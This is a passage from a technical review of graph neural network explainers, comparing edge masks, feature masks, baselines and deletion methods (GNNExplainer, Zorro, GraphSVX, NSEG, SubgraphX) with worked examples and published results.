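*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar et al., 2026) masks only nodes for a similar reason. It studies the reasoning that language models write out before answering. In its graphs, each node is one reasoning step and each edge is a dependency between steps, such as an inference. A GNN predicts from the graph, without the text, whether the final answer is correct. GNNExplainer then learns a node mask, so that each weight measures the importance of one step.

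A node mask is suited to finding which steps matter, but it doesn't show which properties of a step make it matter. To identify those properties, Banfi and colleagues ran a separate regression on the mask's scores. A step's relative position in the reasoning accounted for 54.9% of feature importance when the answer was correct and 22.8% when it was incorrect. The regression shows what kind of step tends to get a high score, but it is less direct evidence of which features the GNN used. A feature mask could have tested that on the GNN itself.

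The same study shows how features can contain graph structure. Each node has six features, of which two give the step's position and four come from its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. If someone masked edges in this GNN but left the features intact, the counts would still include the masked edges.

These features and the edge labels may be enough to achieve most of the GNN's accuracy. A plain neural network that received the pooled node and edge features, but passed no messages, predicted correctness with 68.4% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for the GNN. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either result across data splits (4.1 and 2.3 points).

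### The assumption that features matter equally

Topology-only methods treat every feature alike, though this assumption is usually unstated. He, Mishne and colleagues state it in their work on edge gradients, where they select important edges while "regarding node features to be of equal importance". This is equivalent to setting every entry of the mask M_F to 1. They present the assumption as a choice about the scope of their study and offer no evidence that real features matter equally.

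Their own mathematics shows that features generally don't. In a GNN with one linear layer, the contribution of the edge from u to v is

w · xᵤ = w₁xᵤ₁ + w₂xᵤ₂ + …

where w holds the GNN's weights, one per feature. Suppose there are two features with weights 4 and −3. A neighbour with features (1, 1) contributes 4 − 3 = 1, and a neighbour with features (0.25, 0) also contributes 1. The two edges get the same score. Yet the first neighbour's features pull strongly in opposite directions, while the second neighbour has one feature with a weak effect. Setting the first feature to zero would change the contributions to −3 and 0. (Zero is only one possible baseline value, and choosing one is a difficulty in itself.)

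An edge score is a sum over features, so it can hide a conflict between them. Leaving features intact does no harm when all nodes have identical features, because then only the connections can distinguish one node from another. Many benchmarks for testing explainers have identical node features.

### Benchmarks with constant features

BA-Shapes, one of the most common benchmarks, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped motifs attached, and a node's label depends on its place in a house. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, every node feature in BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycle and Tree-Grid is a vector of ones. *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2021) assigns no node features in its version of BA-Shapes. Amara and colleagues list the features as constant in all five of their synthetic datasets and cite eleven papers that use datasets of this type.

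The labels and annotated explanations in these datasets depend only on structure, so an explainer loses nothing by ignoring features. Its high score is useful evidence that it finds structure when nothing else matters, but not that ignoring features is safe elsewhere. Defending edge masks with such scores is circular, because the designers of the benchmark had already removed the cases in which edge masks would fail. Longa and colleagues recognize part of the problem. After finding that edge explainers did best on their Grid dataset, they warn that its lack of node features "may bias" the comparison.

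Constant features can also exclude some GNNs from the test. Since a GAT's attention weights sum to 1 at each node, nodes that start with identical vectors keep identical vectors, however many layers the GAT has and whatever the edges are. This probably explains why the GAT in Longa and colleagues' study reached the required 95% training accuracy on only two of the six datasets, House-Color and Infection, which were the only ones with informative features. The GAT was therefore excluded from the benchmarks without informative features, although Longa and colleagues describe it as relying strongly on features.

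A method can even do well on these benchmarks without examining the GNN. Personalized PageRank scores parts of a graph by following random walks that keep returning to the node being explained. It uses neither the features nor the trained model, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* includes it among the trivial explanations that can score well. In Amara and colleagues' tests, PageRank gave the most accurate explanations on synthetic data but failed to find the important parts of real graphs.

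Saliency, which uses gradients with respect to the node features, had one of the lowest accuracies on every synthetic dataset but the best overall score on ten real ones. Amara and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to the meaningful features in real data. They also mention the more complex dependencies between nodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of features. The measures differ too, since real datasets have no annotated motifs and their scores combine sufficiency and necessity.

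Better benchmarks are possible. Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen, which generates graphs together with their correct explanations. It can vary a graph's size, how many neighbours its nodes have, and whether connected nodes tend to be alike.

*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) scores edge and feature explanations separately on noisy versions of the standard benchmarks. The table compares the accuracy of its own method, GISST, with that of simple gradients:

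| Benchmark | Edges: gradients | Edges: GISST | Features: gradients | Features: GISST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy BA-House | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Noisy BA-Community | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Noisy Tree-Cycle | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Noisy Tree-Grid | 0.746 | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.880 |

Gradients and GISST never differ by more than 0.01 in edge accuracy, but they differ by 0.08 to 0.20 on features. Gradients are better at finding the important features in the first two benchmarks, and GISST is better in the other two. Edge accuracy overstates how well both methods perform, because most edges lie outside the motifs and are easy to reject. Recall, the share of the important edges that a method finds, is below 0.4 for both methods on every benchmark and differs by less than 0.03 between them. Judged only by their edge scores, the two methods would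 seem equally good.

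## How features are masked and what a masked value means

Scoring features separately requires hiding them, which is harder than hiding edges. Setting an entry of the adjacency matrix to zero removes the edge, but no number always means that a feature is absent. Every feature mask therefore has to replace hidden values with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects which features look important.

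### GNNExplainer's feature mask

GNNExplainer uses one feature mask F, with one entry per feature, for all nodes in the explanation. The simplest form of masking multiplies the features by F. If the GNN doesn't use a feature, hiding it doesn't lower the predicted probability, so the size penalty removes it from the explanation.

Multiplying a feature by a mask weight fails when the feature is informative but its value is 0. Suppose a GNN labels a paper in Cora as "theory" partly because the paper doesn't contain the word "neural". The feature is 0, and 0 times any mask weight is still 0. The weight has no effect on the prediction, so the size penalty pushes it to zero and the word looks unimportant.

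Ying and colleagues therefore fill in masked features with values sampled from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

X_S contains the real features and Z contains the sampled ones. The GNN receives the real value where F is 1 and the sampled value where F is 0. The word "neural" is missing from the paper, so its real value is 0 and the formula gives Z(1 − F). When the sample contains the word, a low F inserts it into the paper and makes "theory" less probable, so training raises F. DGL's version of GNNExplainer lacks this safeguard because it only multiplies the features by the mask.

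Ying and colleagues kept at most five features per explanation and showed the results as two heatmaps, without a score. In the first, for a molecule from MUTAG, the mask highlighted carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, which they count as correct. This is weak evidence, because these four elements make up most organic molecules, and hiding them would disturb almost any GNN that uses atom types. In the second, for BA-Community, a synthetic benchmark with informative features, the mask highlighted the important feature, while gradients also highlighted irrelevant ones.

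### Shared and separate masks

A "feature mask" can be a single vector with one entry per feature, as in *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), or it can have separate entries for each node, as in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). For a graph with 30 nodes and 40 features per node, a shared mask has 40 unknowns and a per-node mask has 30 × 40 = 1,200. In either case, an edge mask adds one unknown per edge.

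A separate mask for each atom can keep "nitrogen" on one atom and hide it on another, but the explainer then has to fit 1,200 weights to a single prediction. Many settings of these weights may reproduce the prediction about equally well, and the penalties determine which one the user sees.

### Zorro

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise in *ZORRO*. Zorro selects a set of nodes and a set of features, and keeps a value only if its node and its feature are both selected. The example graph then needs 30 + 40 = 70 yes-or-no choices. This is less flexible, because Zorro can't keep "nitrogen" on one atom and "charge" on another without keeping both features on both atoms.

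To test a selection, Zorro replaces every other value with a random one from the same column of the dataset and runs the GNN. It does this 100 times and records how often the predicted label stays the same. Funke and colleagues call this share RDT-fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. The search has three steps:

1. Score each node by keeping all of its features and randomizing every other node. Score each feature by keeping it at all nodes and randomizing every other feature. Start with whichever node or feature scores highest.
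2. Try adding each of the ten most promising remaining nodes and features, and keep the addition that gives the highest fidelity.
3. Repeat until fidelity reaches a chosen threshold, either 0.85 or 0.98 in the main experiments.

Zorro leaves the edges in place, so it can show which nodes' features matter but doesn't test the connections, roughly the reverse of what an edge mask does.

An example adapted from Funke and colleagues shows why they replace masked features with random values. Four nodes have one number each, and the model predicts class 1 if the sum is at least 0. Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 0 and −1, and the random replacements are whole numbers from −2 to 3, all equally likely.

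| Values kept | Label when the rest are zero | Label unchanged when the rest are random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | unchanged | 76% |
| 3 | unchanged | 95% |
| 3 and 1 | unchanged | 100% |

With a baseline of zero, an empty explanation is perfectly sufficient, because a sum of 0 also gives class 1. With random values, it still scores 76%, because most random sums are at least 0. Zorro would then stop after one node at the 0.85 threshold and after two at 0.98.

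Funke and colleagues ran their main comparison on three citation networks. These are the results for a GCN on Cora, averaged over 300 nodes:

| Explainer | Label unchanged, zeros | Label unchanged, random values | Effective number of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.71 | about 1,433 |
| PGExplainer | 0.51 | 0.50 | no feature mask |
| Zorro, threshold 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | about 7 |
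| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | about 15 |

The last column converts the entropy of each feature mask into a number of equally weighted features. On Cora, the entropy of GNNExplainer's feature mask was 7.27, the maximum for 1,433 words, so the mask gave nearly every word the same weight. Its entropy was also at or very near the maximum on the other two networks. A mask like this is useless for explaining features, even if the edge mask learned alongside it is good.

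Zorro's lead with random values is unsurprising, since it searches for explanations that do well on that measure. Its lead with zeros is better evidence. The choice of baseline also affects GNNExplainer's scores. The same explanations dropped from 0.89 to 0.71 when random values replaced the zeros, although for a GCN on PubMed the score rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

In another test, Funke and colleagues added up the feature masks for all training nodes and retrained a GCN on the top-ranked words alone. Zorro's top ten words gave 72% accuracy, compared with 79% for all 1,433, and using its top 100 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. GNNExplainer did worse than simple gradients. But this test measures how informative the words are for the task, and the retrained GCN may rely on words the original didn't use.

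On BA-Community, 95% of the nodes Zorro selected at the lower threshold belonged to the annotated house, compared with 40% for GNNExplainer. But Zorro had already reached 92% when the GNN had been trained for only 200 rounds and still labelled every house node incorrectly. That match can't have come from the GNN learning to recognize houses, so the 95% is poor evidence that Zorro's explanations are faithful.

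### GraphSVX

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) uses Shapley values, as SubgraphX does, but scores features as well as nodes. To explain a node's label, it treats every other node and each of the explained node's own features as a player. The example graph has 29 + 40 = 69 players.

GraphSVX samples many groups of players and builds an altered graph for each. A node outside the group loses all its edges, and a feature outside the group takes its average value in the dataset. If a node in the group no longer has a path to the explained node, GraphSVX restores one shortest path and gives the nodes along it average features. It then runs the GNN on every altered graph and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which players are present. The regression gives the most weight to groups with very few or nearly all of the players, which makes its coefficients approximate Shapley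 values.

Recall the node with value 1 whose neighbours have values 3, 0.5 and −1, for a logit of 3.5. If the average value in the dataset is 0.875, the scores on the logit are:

0.875 (starting point) + 0.125 (own feature) + 3 + 0.5 − 1 (neighbours) = 3.5

GraphSVX gives features their own scores only at the explained node, so the first neighbour's score doesn't separate the effect of its value from that of its connection. The same is true of SubgraphX.

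GraphSVX takes several shortcuts that limit those scores further. To save time, it tests features with all other nodes removed, and nodes with all features present, so a feature that matters only in combination with a neighbour gets no credit. It also ignores features close to their average, although an average value can be informative, just as a zero can. Duval and Malliaros report that these features, when included, made up 5% of the total contribution on average.

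Computing a Shapley value requires averaging the model's predictions over the possible values of the hidden features, given the visible ones. GraphSVX instead makes one prediction with the hidden features set to their averages. The two results are equal if the features are independent and the model is linear, but GNNs usually aren't linear. For example, if a model outputs x², and x is equally often −1 and 1, the average output is 1, but the output for the average x is 0.

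BA-Community has ten features, two of which reveal a node's community. GraphSVX found the important features 65% of the time when it changed only the explained node's feature values, and 100% of the time when it changed those values throughout the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood-wide version can't score nodes at the same time, because the effects would overlap. For graph classifiers, GraphSVX likewise scores either nodes or features, so it could not give an explanation for nitrobenzene that covered both.

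GraphSVX assigned 85% of the total contribution to nodes in the annotated motif on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, where features are constant. On BA-Community it assigned them only 20%, so an explanation that showed only the house motif would have left out most of the contribution. Duval and Malliaros attribute the difference to node features and the relation with motifs in the other community, which also matter for the prediction on BA-Community.

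"GraphSVX: Shapley Value Explanations for Graph Neural Networks" added 287 random words to Cora, retrained the GNN and explained 50 predictions. The explanations included almost none of the random words. This is good evidence that GraphSVX leaves out useless features, but not that it finds the useful ones.

### Optimizing necessity and sufficiency together

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, took a measure from causal inference, the probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. They can't compute it exactly, so their method, NSEG, maximizes a lower bound:

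P(label stays with the explanation) + P(label changes without it) − 1

If the bound is negative, they use zero. In the earlier nitrobenzene example, the nitro group alone had a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and the molecule without it had a 0.35 probability, so the bound is 0.90 + (1 − 0.35) − 1 = 0.55.

When both edges and features are masked, the explanation can be removed by changing the edges, the features, or both. NSEG gives each of these three options a weight of one third. For one mutagenic compound, the explanation alone gave a probability of 0.93. Sample changes to the edges, the features and both gave probabilities of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.44, which average 0.41. If those samples were typical, the bound would be 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52.

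NSEG's "feature mask" has only one weight per node, so it is a node mask that sets masked features to zero. Cai and colleagues state that they want to find the nodes whose features matter, not individual features. For molecules whose only node feature is the atom type, masking a whole node's features differs little from masking individual features, because hiding an atom's feature row hides only its element.

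They tested NSEG with and without this second mask. The scores below combine necessity and sufficiency, and 100 is the best possible.

| Dataset | Edge mask only | Both masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 98.56 | 68.38 |
| MSRC_21 (regions of images) | 78.84 | 54.61 |
| BA-Shapes | 86.94 | 87.94 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39.30 | 35.15 |
| Tree-Grid | 99.57 | 84.74 |

The second mask lowered the score on four of the five datasets. On Mutagenicity, most of the loss was in sufficiency. With both masks, keeping only the explanation changed the label of 42% of molecules, compared with 1% for the edge mask alone.

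However, the comparison favours the edge mask, because with that mask alone the GNN still receives the elements of atoms outside the explanation. With both masks, the GNN loses some of that information, so the lower score may be a more accurate measure of how much the explanation contains. The score may also be lower because the altered features disrupt the GNN's predictions, and these results don't distinguish between the two possibilities.

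### Zero, average and sampled values

The same baseline can mean very different things for different features:

| Feature | Zero | Dataset average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atom type, one column per element | an atom of no element | a blend of elements |
| Standardized mutation rate | a gene with an average rate | the same |
| Word present (1) or absent (0) | a paper without the word | a paper with a fraction of the word |

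In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen's feature row is (0, 1, 0). Setting the 1 to zero gives (0, 0, 0), which describes no atom. The GNN was never trained on such a row, so a large change in its prediction may result from the unfamiliar input and be weak evidence that the nitrogen matters.

Standardizing a measurement means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If genes have an average mutation rate of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a rate of 5 becomes 1. Masking that value by setting it to zero gives the gene the average rate of 3, which is a sensible comparison. But if a gene's real rate is 3, masking it changes nothing, even if the GNN relies heavily on the rate.

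Funke and colleagues prefer sampled values to zero because zero may be an impossible value or have a meaning of its own. They also argue that a feature is irrelevant if its value doesn't matter, which is different from the feature being missing.

Sampling has problems too. Zorro draws each value separately from its column, which suits words but not atom types. In nitrobenzene, which has six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, drawing the three columns separately gives exactly one element only 56% of the time, and otherwise gives none or several. Drawing the element as a unit would fix this, although it could still put an oxygen with three neighbours where the nitrogen was.

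Sampling also helps less with informative zeros than GNNExplainer's formula might suggest. When Duval and Malliaros generated random words to resemble Cora's real ones, they gave each a 1.3% chance of appearing in a paper. At that rate, a value sampled to replace a zero is also zero about 99% of the time, so the mask rarely receives a signal that the word's absence mattered.

### Correlated features

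No baseline solves the problem of features that carry the same information. The nitrogen in a nitro group has a formal positive charge, so suppose a GNN uses both facts and its logit is

z = 2 · nitrogen + 2 · charge − 1

Both features are 1, so the logit is 3. Setting either one to zero lowers the logit to 1, which leaves the label unchanged, but setting both to zero lowers it to −1 and flips the label. Either feature is therefore sufficient, and neither is necessary. A mask with a size penalty may keep just one, and a chemist could wrongly conclude that the GNN ignores the other. Shapley values would give each feature a score of 2.

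Something similar seems to be common in real graphs. After finding one explanation, a variant of Zorro searches for others that share none of its feature values. For about half of the 300 nodes, Funke and colleagues found between two and ten such explanations, each with a fidelity of at least 0.85. If the GNN can reach the same label from separate pieces of evidence, removing one piece may change nothing, so a low necessity score doesn't prove that the GNN didn't use that piece.

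Correlation also makes it harder to choose a sampled value. If the explainer replaces the charge with a value drawn from all atoms, it will often create a nitro group with an uncharged nitrogen. Drawing only from atoms in similar positions will usually put the charge back and hide almost nothing. It can also give credit to a feature that the GNN doesn't use, because that feature helps predict the value of one that the GNN does use.

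### Does masking edges avoid the problem?

Deleting edges can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, so these difficulties are a weak reason to leave features alone. In a dataset that includes hydrogen atoms, every carbon in nitrobenzene's ring has three neighbours. Cutting the carbon–nitrogen bond leaves one carbon with only two neighbours and the nitro group attached to nothing. A soft mask can also produce half a bond, which no training molecule contains. Duval and Malliaros call this "introduced evidence", because fractional weights distort the adjacency matrix and give the graph a new meaning.

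In a citation network, removing one citation or one word from a paper is fairly harmless, because the result still looks like an ordinary paper. Masking does less harm when the altered graph closely resembles the training data, and neither edge masks nor feature masks always preserve that resemblance better.

Although SubgraphX's explanations show only structure, the method sets masked node features to zero. On molecules, its scores therefore depend on how the GNN responds to atoms that belong to no element.

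## What removing an edge or a node changes in the network

An edge mask controls which features reach which nodes, even though it leaves the feature matrix X unchanged. In a molecular graph, it can stop an atom's features from reaching the atom's neighbours, but the atom itself and a graph classifier's readout still receive them.

### Features that survive every deletion

Take the earlier node whose neighbours have values 3, 0.5 and −1, and raise its own value from 1 to 5. The logit is now

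z = 5 + 3ω₁ + 0.5ω₂ − ω₃

Removing all three edges lowers z from 7.5 to 5, but the probability only falls from 0.999 to 0.993. The prediction depends almost entirely on the node's own value, which no edge mask can express. At a size penalty of 0.05 per edge, GNNExplainer's best mask is empty, with a loss of 0.007 compared with 0.050 for keeping the first edge. An empty mask at least suggests that the edges don't matter. But if the software always returns the top two edges, a drawing of them would look like any other explanation.

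The same thing happens in graph classifiers. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, tested explainers by retraining. They kept only the highest-scoring edges of each training graph, trained a new GNN on what was left and tested it on complete graphs. When they kept very few edges, many nodes had no edges at all but still had their features. Deleting these isolated nodes lowered accuracy sharply:

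| Dataset | With isolated nodes | Without isolated nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUTAG | 65% | 17% |
| ENZYME | 85% | 65% |

The numbers for MUTAG are odd because it has two classes, so guessing should give about 50%. Guessing would give 17% on ENZYME, which has six classes, so Rezaei and colleagues may have swapped the two datasets in their text. Either way, the isolated nodes raised accuracy a lot. Deleting the isolated nodes made no significant difference on BA3Motifs and Reddit-Binary, which have no node features. This is good evidence that node features were responsible for the increase.

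Rezaei and colleagues recommend deleting isolated nodes, since they want to measure the importance of edges and a lone atom makes no sense in a molecule. But this also deletes the atom's features, so the measured importance of the edges includes the effect of losing those features. Keeping the isolated nodes makes any set of edges look more sufficient than it is, so neither choice measures the connections alone.

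### Two ways to remove an edge

Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression blocks the message sent along the edge but leaves the graph and its normalization unchanged.

Suppose a node receives the messages 6, 3 and 9, and someone removes the first two.

| | Layer that averages | Layer that sums |
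| --- | --- | --- |
| All three messages | 6 | 18 |
| First two removed by structural deletion | 9 | 9 |
| First two removed by message suppression | 3 | 9 |

Under structural deletion, the averaging layer divides the one remaining message, 9, by 1 and returns 9. Under message suppression, the two removed messages become 0 but the layer still divides by 3, so it returns (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3. If larger values favour the predicted class, the first result suggests that the two removed messages counted against the prediction, while the second suggests that they supported it.

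Di Mauro and colleagues derive the size of this gap for the first layer of any GNN that adds up weighted messages:

gap = Σ (c after deletion − c before deletion) × message

The sum runs only over the edges that remain, so the removed messages don't appear in it. In the example, the coefficient c of the remaining message is 1/3 before deletion and 1 after, so the gap is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6. The gap comes entirely from the neighbour whose edge remains, and it depends on that neighbour's features. If its message were 0.9 instead of 9, the gap would be 0.6.

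Structural deletion can also change the weight on a node's own features. In a GCN, the ring carbon next to the nitrogen has d = 4 (three neighbours plus one). Deleting the carbon–nitrogen bond lowers d to 3, which raises the weight on each of the carbon's two ring bonds from 0.29 to 0.33 and the weight on its own vector, 1/d, from 0.25 to 0.33. Deleting all three of the carbon's bonds leaves its own features in place and raises their weight to 1. Under message suppression, the weight on the carbon's own features stays at 0.25.

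### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give exactly the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

1. Adding a message of zero never changes the pooled result. A sum meets this condition, but an average doesn't, because the zero counts in the denominator.
2. The coefficient on each remaining edge doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

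The readout must also depend only on the final node vectors. A GIN meets both conditions because it sums messages and gives each a coefficient of 1. A GCN fails the second because its coefficients depend on the number of neighbours. GATv2, a later version of the GAT, also fails it because its attention weights at each node sum to 1, so removing one edge raises the weights of the others.

To show that the failures can change a model's output, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of removals on a small graph with untrained models. The largest difference in the logit was 0 for a GIN, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, it was 0 when the model summed messages and 0.410 when it averaged them with the same weights.

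The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer could multiply each of n messages by n and then average them. It would fail both conditions, but the two failures would cancel out because the result is a sum.

The second condition is easy to overlook. *COMBINEX* (2025) presents an explainer that changes both edges and features, and includes a proof that giving an edge zero weight is equivalent to removing it. The layer in the proof divides the sum of messages by the node's degree, but the proof accounts only for the lost message and not for the change in degree. The result holds if the software computes the degree from the new weights, but the averaging example above is a counterexample if the software uses the original degree.

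*Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) deals with graphs in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Its method performs structural deletion, because it recomputes all degrees after a removal so that the normalization matches the new connections.

GNNExplainer's objective multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, which looks like structural deletion. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that PyG's version instead multiplies each message by its mask weight after normalization, so it suppresses messages. GraphMask also acts on messages, but it replaces them with a learned vector instead of zero.

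### Crossing the two interventions

The choice of intervention matters both when an explainer alters the network to score the edges and when an evaluator alters it again to test those scores. Di Mauro and colleagues designed an experiment that pairs each intervention used for scoring with each one used for testing.

They scored edges with integrated gradients, a method that gradually raises every edge's mask value from 0 to 1 and averages each edge's gradient along the way. In one version, raising the value also changes the normalization or attention weights, as structural deletion would. In the other, it only scales the message sent along the edge. The two versions produced a structural ranking and a message-based ranking of the edges in each graph.

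They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges in each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression, and measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell each time. A ranking's score is the area under the resulting curve, so a larger score means that removing its top edges lowered the logit more.

The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets, five real and four synthetic, in 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models (ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers) and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

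Nine combinations used a GIN, for which the theory predicts no difference between the interventions. In all nine, the logit differed by less than 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded two of the other 13 combinations because the models had learned almost nothing about their dataset, Tox21. That left eight combinations with a GCN and three with a GATv2.

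In 10 of these 11, the comparison between the two rankings depended on how the evaluator removed edges. In nine, each ranking scored higher under the intervention that had produced it. These are five of the 11 results:

| Dataset and architecture | Lead of structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of message ranking under message suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 |
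| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

The sum of the two leads is the total effect of matching the explainer to the evaluator. On Synth-Dist, the message ranking did better under both interventions, but by a much larger margin under message suppression. Only the BA-2Motifs combination had no clear effect. Its total was −0.263 (95% interval −0.561 to 0.064), and the estimate was positive for two-layer models and negative for deeper ones.

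BA-MultiShapes has constant node features and the largest total effect of the 11 datasets, so the two interventions can give different results even when features carry no information. For molecules, whose features are informative, the experiment doesn't separate the influence of the features from that of the connections. Neither intervention changes the node features X or removes any nodes, so isolated atoms still contribute to the readout.

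Some of the results depend on how bonds are ranked and how the effect is measured. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the two directions of each bond separately, so removing one direction could leave the other in place. When they treated each bond as a unit, all 11 combinations showed the effect, and in all 11 each ranking performed best under its own intervention. When they measured the predicted probability instead of the logit, the effect became clear on BA-2Motifs but disappeared on SPMotif, another synthetic dataset.

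The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. Di Mauro and colleagues ran PyG's version with only an edge mask and tested each ranking under both message suppression and structural deletion. The same ranking got clearly different scores in seven of the 11 combinations, with suppression scoring higher in five and deletion in two. They also built a structural version of GNNExplainer and tested both versions under both interventions, but each version did better under its own intervention in only four combinations.

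The researchers call these results exploratory because running GNNExplainer again on the same graph often produced a quite different ranking. In a pilot with up to 1,600 optimization steps, they could not establish that the rankings had settled. The scores show that the choice of evaluator can matter for GNNExplainer too, but they don't show that one way of building its mask is reliably better.

Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither intervention correct in general. A chemist who asks what the GNN would predict if a bond didn't exist needs structural deletion, even though the resulting molecule may be impossible. Message suppression is better for testing whether the GNN uses the messages sent along the bond, but it can create internal states that never occurred in training.

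### Deleting a node or zeroing its features

There are even more ways to remove a node. An explainer can delete it together with its edges, cut its edges but leave it in the graph, or keep all its edges and replace its features. These have different effects on the rest of the network:

| | Node's own features | Neighbours' degrees | Can pass on other nodes' features | Counted in the readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
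| Delete the node | gone | lower | no | no |
| Cut its edges | unchanged | lower | no | yes |
| Set its features to zero | zero | unchanged | yes | yes |
| Set its features to the average | average | unchanged | yes | yes |

Setting a node's features to zero is a feature mask under another name, and the result can be very different from deleting the node.

Suppose a two-layer GNN counts oxygens by adding each atom's value to its neighbours' values in every layer. Each oxygen starts with a value of 1 and every other atom with 0. In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen has a value of 2 after the first layer, and the ring carbon next to it has a value of 2 after the second. Setting the nitrogen's features to zero doesn't change these values, because its starting value was already 0 and it still passes on what it receives from the oxygens. Deleting the nitrogen reduces the carbon's value to 0. A method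 that zeroes features would therefore give the nitrogen no importance for the carbon's value, even though all the carbon's information about the oxygens comes through the nitrogen.

SubgraphX zeroes features when it scores a subgraph, and its code matches the published method. In DIG, the library that contains Yuan and colleagues' code, the setting that controls this defaults to `'zero_filling'`, and the alternative is `'split'`. The same setting controls the final test of the explanation, so by default DIG builds and evaluates the explanation with the same intervention. If the pattern that Di Mauro and colleagues found for edges also holds for nodes, this default would favour SubgraphX over methods that remove nodes differently.

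A separate implementation, DGL's *Torch Module for SubgraphX*, multiplies each node's features by 0 or 1 and runs the GNN on the original graph. In both libraries, SubgraphX prunes nodes and their edges only while it searches for candidate subgraphs. The published algorithm zeroes the features of all nodes outside the candidate and the sampled group, but DGL leaves those of distant nodes intact, which could change the scores.

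*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) tests how well zeroing features hides part of a molecule. It compares pairs of molecules that share a part and masks everything outside that part. Perfect masking would make a GNN's predictions for the two molecules identical. In three test settings, the predictions differed by 2.81, 2.52 and 2.91 without masking, and by 2.08, 1.60 and 1.80 after the masked atoms' features were set to zero.

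More than 60% of the difference remained in every setting. This is probably partly because the GNN still receives the number of zeroed atoms and their connections. The GNN may also respond unpredictably to atoms whose features match no element.

*MBExplainer* (2024) similarly sets a node's features to zero and calls this "pruning" the node, although the node and its edges stay in the graph. It standardizes features first, so zero is the average value. PGM-Explainer, as Duval and Malliaros describe it, gives excluded nodes average features and also leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (2025) criticizes earlier Shapley methods for focusing mainly on node attributes, and proposes one that gives more weight to the effects of structural changes.

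### How GraphSVX reconnects distant nodes

Duval and Malliaros say that cutting all of an excluded node's edges, as GraphSVX does, completely removes the node's effect on the prediction. That is true when the GNN is labelling a different node, because an isolated node can't send messages to that node. In a graph classifier, an isolated node would still contribute its own features to the readout.

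Cutting an excluded node's edges can also hide the effect of more distant nodes. Suppose GraphSVX is explaining a GNN's label for the ring carbon next to the nitro group, and the current group of players includes one oxygen but not the nitrogen. Isolating the nitrogen also disconnects the oxygen from the carbon, so the oxygen would seem to have no effect on the label.

GraphSVX therefore restores the shortest path between the two nodes, which runs through the nitrogen, and gives the nitrogen average features. It thus masks the excluded nitrogen by changing its features instead of its edges.

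This lets the oxygen's features reach the carbon, but adding the oxygen to the group also restores the carbon–nitrogen bond and puts an atom with average features next to the carbon. In a GCN, the extra bond also changes the carbon's normalization. Whenever the nitrogen isn't already in the group, the oxygen's score includes the effects of all these changes.

The published description is also inconsistent about the features of nodes along a restored path. In the text, these nodes get average features, but in the pseudocode they get a copy of the explained node's features. In this example, copying would give the nitrogen a carbon's features. If there are several shortest paths, the pseudocode picks one at random. Two carbons on opposite sides of a benzene ring have two shortest paths between them, and the choice can affect the score when the atoms along the two paths have different neighbours.

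## When a subgraph can state the reason for a prediction

A set of edges and nodes may not be able to express the reason behind a prediction, no matter how the explainer removes edges. Highlighting a nitro group works well when the reason is that the molecule contains one, but it is much less clear what to highlight when the reason is that the molecule has no nitro group or has more carbons than oxygens.

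Azzolin and colleagues worked out part of the answer mathematically in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They compare two definitions of a subgraph that is enough to produce a label.

### Minimal subgraphs and prime implicants

A minimal label-preserving subgraph (or minimal subgraph) is the smallest part of a graph that the model labels the same way as the whole graph when given only that part. Azzolin and colleagues call it a "trivial explanation".

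A prime implicant, a term from logic, must pass a stricter test. Adding back any amount of the rest of the graph must leave the label unchanged, and the subgraph must contain nothing that could be removed without losing this guarantee.

In symbols, let g be the classifier, G the graph and R a non-empty subgraph of G. R is a minimal subgraph if

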